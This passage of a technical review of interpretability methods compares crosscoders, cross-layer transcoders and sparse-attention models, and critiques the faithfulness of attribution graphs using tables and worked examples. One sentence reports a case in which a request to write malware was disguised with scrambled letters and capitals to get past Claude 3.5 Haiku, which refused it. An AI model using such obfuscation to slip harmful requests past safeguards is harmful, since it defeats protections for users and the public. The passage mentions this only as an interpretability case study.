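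They also measured reconstruction error and tested how well single latents identify categories of text, such as a particular language, topic or sentiment. For each category, they chose the latent that did best on training examples and tested it on new ones. The table gives the error and the average F1 score over six of these tasks. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected, and a perfect score is 100.

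| Model | Measure | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
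| | F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder had the highest error on every model. On three models, its F1 score was also 13 to 18 points below that of the SAEs, but on GPT-2 small it was about 2 points above. The higher score on GPT-2 small is due entirely to one task, recognising the language of a text, on which the crosscoder scored 85.0 and the SAE 67.4. On the other five tasks, the crosscoder averaged 64.2 and the SAE 65.4.

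Demou and colleagues report even larger gains on a second measure, the distance between a latent's activations on texts inside and outside a category. On Gemma 2 2B, this distance rose about a thousandfold, but the figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling a latent's activations and halving the length of its decoder directions doubles the distance without changing the reconstruction, and Demou and colleagues did not fix that length.

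Finally, Demou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each latent responded to a shared meaning or to a surface pattern, such as digits or closing brackets. The number of latents judged to respond to a shared meaning rose from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 160 to 2,045 on GPT-2 small. Surface latents also became more common on every model except Gemma 2 2B, because the judge could classify more latents. The researchers acknowledge that an inexpensive judge does not always make this distinction reliably.

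### Does low functional coherence mean failure?

A latent can describe a feature at many layers without depending on many layers. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 at all eight layers. One encoder reads its full strength from a single layer, and another reads an eighth of it from each layer. Both produce an activation of 1 on the same tokens, and with the same decoder they produce identical reconstructions. But functional coherence is 1 for the first encoder and 8 for the second.

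Neighbouring layers of the residual stream carry nearly the same information, so real crosscoders can often read a feature from either one layer or several. Weakly causal crosscoders read from only one layer by design, so their functional coherence is always 1, even for a latent that correctly follows a feature through the rest of the model. Demou and colleagues give digit detectors as an example of low coherence, but a digit is probably just as easy to recognise from one layer as from eight.

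A latent can also detect a jointly computed feature and still have low functional coherence. In the grid of nine topics, each of two MLPs writes half of the violin feature. A crosscoder trained on the two MLP outputs needs both to identify violins, so its violin latent has a functional coherence of 2, the maximum for two layers. A crosscoder trained on the residual stream, as in these experiments, can read the complete sum after the second MLP and ignore the earlier layer. Its violin latent then has a functional coherence of 1, even though the model computes the feature in the same way.

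Setting a layer to zero also creates an input that never occurs in the model. Residual-stream activations usually have a nonzero average, and an encoder may rely on it. If the average activation at layer 5 adds 3 to a latent's input and the bias subtracts 3, setting layer 5 to zero can stop the latent from activating even if that layer carries no specific information about the feature. Replacing the layer's activation with its average, or with its value on another token, would be a fairer test.

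The comparison between designs is uneven for the same reason. With a masking probability of 5 per cent and eight layers, about a third of training tokens have at least one missing layer (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). The masked fmxcoder, unlike the standard crosscoder, was therefore trained on the kind of input that the test uses.

The 10⁻⁸ that Demou and colleagues add to the denominator of Sₗ to avoid dividing by zero also creates a numerical problem. If removing a layer raises a latent's activation from zero to just 0.01 on one token, that token adds a million to the sum used to compute the average. The formula as written includes tokens on which the latent is silent, so unless the researchers excluded them in practice, a few could determine which layer seems dominant.

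The score still shows that standard crosscoder latents rarely combine evidence from many layers, which decoder norms alone would not reveal. It does not establish whether this makes the latents worse descriptions of the model.

### Where the gains come from

Factorisation without masking gave the best F1 score on all four models, but did not raise functional coherence. Adding masking raised coherence and lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. Higher coherence therefore can't explain the gains in F1.

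Further runs on Pythia-410M show the same trade-off. As Demou and colleagues increased the masking probability from 0 to 10 per cent, functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4, while F1 fell by up to 14 points. When they instead cut the number of parameters to an eighth, reconstruction error more than doubled, but coherence without masking stayed between 1.5 and 2.1.

The evidence that coherent latents are more meaningful is also limited. The examples contrast latents from the two extremes of one dictionary, such as one for US states and cities with a coherence of 6.9 and one for digits with a coherence of 1.0. The language model judged only the standard crosscoder and the version with both changes, so its results don't show which change produced more meaningful latents.

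Factorisation probably helps by making training easier. Multiplying out an fmxcoder's small matrices gives the weights of an ordinary crosscoder with the same behaviour. A standard crosscoder could therefore have reached the lower error, but training did not produce those weights. Factorisation also places little restriction on the weights. In Pythia-410M, each latent's matrix Bᵢ has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, almost as many as the 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 encoder weights of a standard crosscoder latent.

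Demou and colleagues trained all the crosscoder variants with the same learning rate, which might suit one design better than another. Tuning the standard crosscoder separately would show how much of the gap is due to poor optimisation. Their standard crosscoder also differed from the original in selecting a fixed average number of latents per token and having no penalty on decoder norms. These differences may partly explain the flat decoder norms they observed over eight middle layers.

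The comparison with SAEs by Demou and colleagues is less favourable to crosscoders than the original one, in which Lindsey and colleagues matched the total number of latents. Demou and colleagues used the same settings for both methods, which implies that an SAE had 16,384 latents for one layer while a crosscoder had 16,384 for eight. The crosscoder's higher error is therefore unsurprising. But the factorised version had the same number of latents as the standard crosscoder and still matched or beat the SAEs' error on three models, so having fewer latents per layer does not fully explain the standard crosscoder's higher error.

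All the main results come from one training run per model and design, so it is unclear how much they would vary between runs. They also cover only middle layers, such as layers 8 to 15 of the 24 in the Pythia models, where neighbouring layers are likely to be similar. Features that form near the start or end of the model fall outside this range.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) obtained better results with standard crosscoders. They compared several kinds of dictionary on eight models, with five training runs each. To test steering, they changed the activations of latents associated with positive sentiment, after adjusting each method to change the model's output distribution by the same amount. On GPT-2 small, this shifted the probability that a classifier rated the generated text as positive by 0.149 with crosscoders,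 0.138 with TopK SAEs and 0.124 with classic SAEs. Crosscoders beat classic SAEs on all eight models, both in this test and in one on truthfulness. Their new method, which trains each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer, did better still.

They also found that crosscoder latents had more concentrated links to latents at the next layer. On GPT-2 small, a latent's five strongest links accounted for 35 per cent of the total, compared with 21 per cent for classic SAEs. This is weaker evidence, because a crosscoder uses the same latents at both layers, so the concentration is partly a result of its design. The low F1 scores still stand, since they measure something different, but the steering results make it unlikely that standard crosscoders are simply worse than separate SAEs.

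### Co-occurrence and causal steps

Even a crosscoder with perfect reconstruction and meaningful latents would describe only which patterns of activity occur together across layers. Like separate dictionaries, it could not show whether one layer wrote a feature and later layers preserved it, or several layers computed it jointly.

An acausal crosscoder can attribute information to a layer that doesn't yet contain it. After the first MLP in the grid example, nothing in the residual stream distinguishes violins from harbours or taxes. The crosscoder can detect violins from the later layer, activate its violin latent, and use that latent to reconstruct the earlier layer too. The latent then seems to be present at both layers, although the model could not have used the distinction at the earlier one.

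Causal crosscoders avoid this problem, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the computation they describe probably still differs from the model's own. When a researcher attributes a response at layer 10 directly to a latent at layer 1, the explanation omits the layers in between, which may have rotated the feature, strengthened it, or removed and rebuilt it. The shorter graph is easier to read partly because it leaves out these steps.

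This also makes interventions ambiguous. A researcher deletes an SAE latent by subtracting its contribution at one layer, but a crosscoder latent contributes to many layers. If layer 1 writes a feature with strength 1 and it persists unchanged through eight layers, subtracting it once at layer 1 removes it from all of them. Subtracting it at each of the eight layers leaves a strength of −7 by the last. The right way to delete the feature depends on which layers wrote it, which the crosscoder does not determine.

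Crosscoders also miss attention, because they combine layers at a single token position. Training one on attention outputs would leave open the same questions as attention-output dictionaries do. A strictly causal crosscoder can't in general predict what attention brings from other tokens, because that information may not yet be in the activations at the token the latent reads from. Lindsey and colleagues therefore considered using strictly causal crosscoders only for the MLP layers and treating attention as linear, with attention patterns fixed for each prompt.

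## Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

The strictly causal crosscoder for MLP layers is usually called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Researchers at Anthropic built their attribution graphs on it because it makes the effect of one latent on another easy to calculate and keeps the graphs short. But the graphs take the attention patterns as given, and a CLT can predict the MLP layers' outputs without computing them by the same steps.

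### How a CLT predicts the MLP layers

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer, so tracing from one latent to the next no longer requires going through the layer's own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to describe circuits through MLP layers in terms that hold for any input.

An ordinary, per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer. A CLT has latents at every layer, and each of them can also write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows, where hₗ is the residual stream that MLP layer l reads and ŷₗ is the predicted output of that layer:

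zₗ = σ(Uₗ hₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ

The nonlinearity σ is a JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each matrix Dₖ→ₗ holds the directions that the latents of layer k write to the output of layer l. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σₐ tanh(c · ‖dₐ‖ · zₐ)

where yₗ is the true output, dₐ joins all the directions of latent a into one long vector, and λ and c are settings that the researcher chooses.

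The extra decoders increase the compute needed for training. A CLT for 17 MLP layers has 17 × 18 ÷ 2 = 153 decoder matrices, while a set of per-layer transcoders has 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 processor, and one with 5 million latents for the 9B model about 3,800 hours. They still found that CLTs perform at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs far fewer latents to reach the same performance.

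Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model, in which the attention layers still run as usual. On a varied set of prompts, the replacement model built from the largest CLT for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. The prompts were moderately hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors also compound, because each layer works on the imperfect output of the layers before it.

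A model whose outputs differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt.

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream).
2. They replace the MLP layers with the CLT's latents.
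3. They hold the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values.
4. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction, as a constant.

The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the latents are right. Even a CLT with random weights would match the original, because the added constants would correct all of its errors.

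The advantage of the construction is that the only nonlinearities left are the thresholds of the latents themselves. Everything between one latent and the next is a fixed linear map, so the direct effect of a source latent s on a target latent t is a single number:

effect of s on t = zₛ × wₛ→ₜ

The weight wₛ→ₜ is the sum over all linear routes from the directions that s writes, through residual connections and the OV circuits of attention heads, to the direction that t reads. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The contributions from all sources add up exactly to the target's input before its threshold.

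These numbers are the links of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which hold the constants from step 4. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, someone used scrambled letters and capitals to disguise a request to write malware, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal latents.

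Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning keeps only the nodes and links that most influence the output, typically about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 links.

### Shortening a chain of seven steps

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. A feature written once by an early layer therefore becomes a shrinking share of the stream, and later layers have to amplify it to keep it readable. Per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time a layer does this.

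Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path in which every latent represented Copenhagen. In the CLT graph, latents at layer 1 replaced the whole path, because they could write "Copenhagen" directly to all the later MLP outputs. Shorter paths also make a trace less fragile, since a per-layer path breaks if the dictionary lacks the Copenhagen latent at just one layer.

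The shorter CLT graph, however, omits interactions that appear in the per-layer graph. There, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforce one another over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does the same, the CLT is unfaithful to it here.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both first take the absolute value of each link's weight, then rescale the links into each node to sum to 1.

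- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node.

Suppose an output gets 80 per cent of its input from one latent and 20 per cent from an error node, and the latent gets half of its own input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. With weights of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the latent, it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it counts partial explanations, while the replacement score counts only the input that can be traced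 all the way back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues publish example graphs for the two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million latents in total.

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

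The two graphs for the second prompt are almost equally complete, but their replacement scores are far apart. Path length alone could explain most of this difference. If about 80 per cent of the influence survives each step, then 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 of it survives a path of 2.3 steps. With the per-layer figure of 0.78, 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 survives a path of 3.7 steps. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match with the replacement scores may be partly luck. But it suggests that a CLT can score higher by taking fewer steps, whether or not the original model does.

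Open CLTs now reach similar or better scores on small models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. For this model and GPT-2, they report about 70 to 80 per cent of variance explained, a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. These scores can't be compared directly with those above because the models, prompts and sparsity levels differ.

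### What frozen attention leaves out

The graphs are most informative when the MLP layers determine the output. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer on separate paths. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" latents' activations, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed while the size stayed roughly right, as predicted from the graph.

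The graph treats attention patterns as constants, so it shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)" but did not show how the model had picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

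The omission can be hard to notice. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by changing where heads attended, but a reader of the graph could easily conclude that it did not matter.

The scores also don't measure how well the graph explains attention patterns. If a CLT predicted every MLP output perfectly, the graph would have no error nodes and both scores would be 1, but it would still not explain any attention weights. The graph treats these weights as constants, which have no inputs that could count as missing, so completeness here means completeness given the attention patterns.

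The usual interventions do not reveal the gap either. When Ameisen and colleagues changed latent activations to test a graph, they kept the attention patterns frozen at their original values. The changes therefore could not redirect an attention head and alter the answer that way.

A graph of active latents also omits inactive ones, even when their inactivity affects the output. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and latents for well-known people suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the graph doesn't include them. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, revealed them.

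### Matching the output by another route

A transcoder is a hypothesis about how the model computes, and it can be wrong even when its predictions are accurate. A dictionary that only describes activations can be hard to use, but it involves no such hypothesis. Shi and colleagues likewise treat the claim that something can substitute for part of a network as different in strength from the claim that it explains that part causally.

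Olah (2025) constructs a simple case in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he asks readers to treat with low confidence. The model computes the absolute value of each input separately, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. When Olah makes 5 per cent of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learns an additional latent that detects this one example and produces the whole answer for it.

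The original model does not memorise the repeated example. The transcoder does because one active latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than three, and Olah found that this tendency grew with both the amount of repetition and the pressure for sparsity. The transcoder's predictions on the repeated example are still right. But if the third input drops slightly, only the third output of the original model changes, while the memorising latent weakens all three outputs.

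This difference is visible in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. In Olah's experiment, adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians removed the memorising latent. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that are unrelated to the active features.

#### The cost of an extra step

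Olah notes that a per-layer transcoder can depart from the model's computation only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every layer. A CLT is less constrained, because a latent can predict a later layer's output without reading that layer's input. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective rewards CLTs for departing from the model's computation in this way.

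They built a two-layer model by hand to compute whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. With inputs of +1 for true and −1 for false, the layers compute

- layer 0: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
- layer 1: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For example, a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1 give e = g = 1 and f = h = 0, so i = 1. The model needs the results of layer 0 before it can compute i.

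Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure for sparsity, it predicted both layers perfectly without activating any latents at layer 1. Four latents at layer 0 each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly to layer 1. Four more handled the cases in which one of the pairs fails. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model did recover the second step, with latents at layer 1 that read only e, f, g and h.

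Erasing e, f, g and h between the layers distinguishes the two accounts. The original model can then no longer produce i, but the CLT predicts that i will still be produced, because the CLT computes i directly from a, b, c and d.

The sparsity penalty creates the shortcut. Suppose a latent writes to a single layer and c · ‖d‖ · z equals 1, so its penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76. If it also writes to a second layer with equal strength, the norm of the joined vector grows by a factor of √2 and the penalty rises to tanh(1.41) = 0.89. The second output adds only 0.13 to the penalty, while a separate latent at the later layer would add another 0.76.

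Lange and colleagues suggest replacing the length of the joined vector with the sum of the separate lengths, though they had not tested this. In the example, the penalty would then rise to tanh(2) = 0.96. A second output would add 0.20 to the penalty, still far less than a second latent would, because the tanh flattens out. This may be why a commenter on their post who tried the change on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how activity was spread over the layers. Limiting each latent to the next few layers would block long shortcuts more directly, but it would also split features that really persist.

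#### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The evidence from real models is weaker, and Lange and colleagues call it preliminary. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small in the same way. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from latents at layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

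Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would a CLT working as intended. If a feature appears at layer 0 and persists to layer 10, a CLT should represent it with one latent at layer 0 and none in later layers. Lange and colleagues recognise that the two cases can look identical.

Their case study examines Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders have latents in late layers that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more verbs of that form. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence.

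Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT, which traced "sell" almost directly to latents for individual tokens. On the per-layer account, the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction, whereas on the CLT account it looks the word up. The interventions show that the verb direction affects the prediction, so the CLT has probably missed something. But they don't establish that the whole per-layer graph is right, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain steps the model doesn't take.

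### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their graphs by intervention. They deleted every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the influence the graphs predicted. A latent's influence in the graph also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its activation or its direct link to the output did.

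Part of this success is automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another comes from multiplying fixed weights, and an intervention is almost certain to confirm it. The informative tests are of indirect effects, where latent A is predicted to affect B, and B to affect C.

A stricter test compared the original model with the local replacement model as a whole, by making the same change to both and measuring how similar the effects were. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over the following layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. Larger CLTs were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

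Per-layer transcoders did not do clearly better. Their cosine similarities were about the same, and their errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster after that. If shortcuts were the main source of unfaithfulness, per-layer transcoders should have a larger advantage, because they can't skip layers. Both kinds may share other faults, such as the memorising latents in Olah's example.

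The case studies used coarser tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of related latents, often had to push activations well below zero to see an effect, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group of latents matters in roughly the expected way, but a CLT with the wrong intermediate steps could also pass them.

### Transcoder latents compared with neurons

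One can also compare transcoder latents with the MLP layer's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for 13 open per-layer transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for latents whose input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

These latents are a minority of each dictionary but account for about half or more of all activity in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activity rises from 58 per cent in the 1B model to 83 per cent in the 27B model. Their share is much lower in early layers.

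Three results suggest that the neuron-like latents are more faithful than the others. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to that of the real MLP. The similarity was also about 0.3 with the neuron-like latents alone, but only about 0.05 with all the others together. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, and in most of their settings, most of the latents that appeared both times were neuron-like. In one common type of transcoder, the other latents often stayed close to their random starting directions.

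They also built a replacement for the MLP from its own most active neurons, followed by one trained linear map. It reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Transcoders were clearly better for narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases. For 76 per cent of phrases, the strongest example of the best transcoder latent contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons.

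For CLTs, the comparison is preliminary. In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents that wrote more to later layers were less similar to any neuron. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. They state that two small models are not enough to decide whether the remaining latents are faithful, and that they compared Jacobians rather than the effects of interventions.

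The latents of a CLT that works as intended would also have low similarity to single neurons. In the grid of nine topics, each neuron responds to three topics. A correct latent for violins responds to one, so if the topics' input directions are at right angles, its encoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the input weights of either neuron involved. The test would classify this latent as unlike any neuron, although it describes the joint computation exactly. Breaking the connection between two layers, as in the example with e, f, g and h, would be a better test. If the layers work in parallel, the feature should remain.

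### Putting attention back into the graph

Replacing the attention layers as well would give the graph a node for each attention step. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with cross-layer attention-output latents, but their approach still treats the attention patterns as constants.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders for the MLP layers with Lorsa, which computes its own attention patterns. In the graphs on Neuronpedia, circles represent transcoder latents and triangles represent Lorsa heads. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the query latents, key latents and query-key pairs that contributed most to its attention. A researcher can therefore use the graph to trace a link between two tokens back to a head and investigate why that head attended where it did.

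It is hard to judge how well this works in practice, because Neuronpedia's page gives no reconstruction errors and no replacement or completeness scores for the combined graphs. The scores would also need careful interpretation, because additional nodes make paths longer. If 90 per cent of the influence survives each step, a path with one MLP step has a replacement score of 0.90. Splitting off an attention step with the same loss lowers the score to 0.81, even though the graph then explains more.

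Lorsa's weaknesses carry over to the combined graphs. Its errors add to those of the transcoders. Many of its heads also share one query-key circuit, so the list of contributing pairs may reflect a matching rule of the whole group rather than of the individual head in the graph.

### Training the model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the model instead of the description. They continue training an existing model so that its heads read from as few tokens as possible. Each attention weight gets a gate, which is open with a probability that depends on the query and key:

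output(i) = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ v(j), where Gᵢⱼ is 1 with probability sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ) and otherwise 0.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure for sparsity increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above. An additional term keeps the new model's predictions close to the old one's.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links still in use |
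|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The GPT-2 model worked on sequences of 64 tokens, which allow 2,080 pairs of positions per head. If the percentage refers to these pairs, an average head uses about five of them.

The sparse models are much easier to analyse. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, Draye, Lei and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90 per cent of the original GPT-2's behaviour and 9 for the sparse version's. Across several tasks, explaining the sparse models' behaviour took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

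They also trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2. In the sparse version, a link between two latents in the attribution graph passed through 3.4 times fewer heads, and identifying the heads behind all the links in a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these heads depended mainly on latents for "opposite" and "large", and the queries on latents for tokens in quotation marks or brackets. Draye, Palit and colleagues plan to add attention to the CLT-Forge graphs in the same way.

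These findings describe the sparse model. Training changed all the weights of GPT-2, and a set of low-rank adjustments in OLMo, to move information along fewer routes. If the original model spreads a behaviour over 61 heads, the sparse model may have dropped some redundancy, but it may also use a different method. A nearly equal loss doesn't rule this out, for the same reason that a CLT's accurate predictions don't prove that it computes them the way the model does.

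The "opposite" example is a reason for some caution. Draye, Lei and colleagues consider their result consistent with that of Kamath and colleagues for Haiku. But in Haiku, weakening the "opposite" latents in the queries changed the answer, whereas in the sparse GPT-2 these latents act through the keys. The models are very different, so the original GPT-2 might work either way. One could test directly whether the explanation carries over by deleting the five heads in the original and checking whether the preference for "small" falls as it does in the sparse version.

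## Computation spread over many components and tokens

Transcoders, crosscoders and sparse attention layers all explain an output through fairly few active units. This works less well when attention heads can substitute for one another, when a model represents a quantity as a position on a curve, or when a result depends a little on each of many tokens.

### Heads that compensate for one another

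The usual way to test a component's importance is to delete it and measure the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applied this test to whole attention layers of a language model similar to DeepMind's Chinchilla. It measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's prediction, with and without one attention layer's output. After the deletion, one later attention layer contributed substantially more, which partly made up for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had less influence, possibly because they normally erase some of what attention writes. The model was never trained with parts randomly switched off, so such training did not cause the compensation.

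Deleting a single component can understate its role. If a head adds 5 to the right answer's logit, and a later head adds an extra 4 when the first is deleted, the deletion lowers that logit by only 1.

Some of this compensation happens even when no other head or MLP layer changes what it does. Before computing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Deleting a head often shrinks the stream, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and comes out larger. In a simplified stream with two dimensions, suppose the head adds 3 in the direction of the answer, and everything else adds 3 in that direction and 4 at right angles to it.

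| | Answer direction | Length of stream | Answer direction after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 7.21 | 0.83 |
| Head deleted, old length | 3 | 7.21 | 0.42 |
| Head deleted, new length | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

The deletion should have cost 0.42, but the change in length restores 0.18 of it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect using a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. Because attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, only the final normalisation comes after the head, so any compensation must come from it. For other heads, the researchers split the compensation between normalisation, later heads and later MLP layers. They found this compensation extremely hard to summarise as a share of a head's direct effect, because it was noisy and the ratio often took extreme values.

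The compensation in the "Aunt Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work through attention patterns, because Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads once they froze the other heads' patterns. They propose that a head in a later layer starts attending when an earlier one stops, but they left a detailed test for future work. Such a head would be missing from an attribution graph of the original prompt because it does nothing there.

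*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) describes what different interventions can detect. Noising runs the model on the normal prompt but replaces a component's activation with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising does the opposite, running the model on the altered prompt and restoring an activation from the normal one. The table shows the activation of a component B that depends on two others, A₁ and A₂.

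| How B combines its inputs | Normal prompt | Same, with A₁ replaced | Altered prompt | Same, with A₁ restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing A₁ has no effect under OR, so noising can miss one or both of two backup paths. Most methods for finding circuits use noising. Chen and colleagues search with both noising and denoising. They classify a link as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising does, and as part of a sum if both do. If the two searches aren't equally sensitive, some links in sums are misclassified. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

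This scheme assumes that both paths are active on the normal prompt. Both searches would miss a backup head that becomes active only after the main head fails, because restoring the backup head's normal activation would not restore the behavior. Finding it requires deleting the main head and then looking for what changed.

### Quantities on a curve

Haiku can continue a text of fixed line width and break the lines in the right places, even though it receives tokens rather than letters. To do this, it must track the length of the current line and determine whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions of the activation space. The model builds this count from token lengths. Attention heads then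 "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

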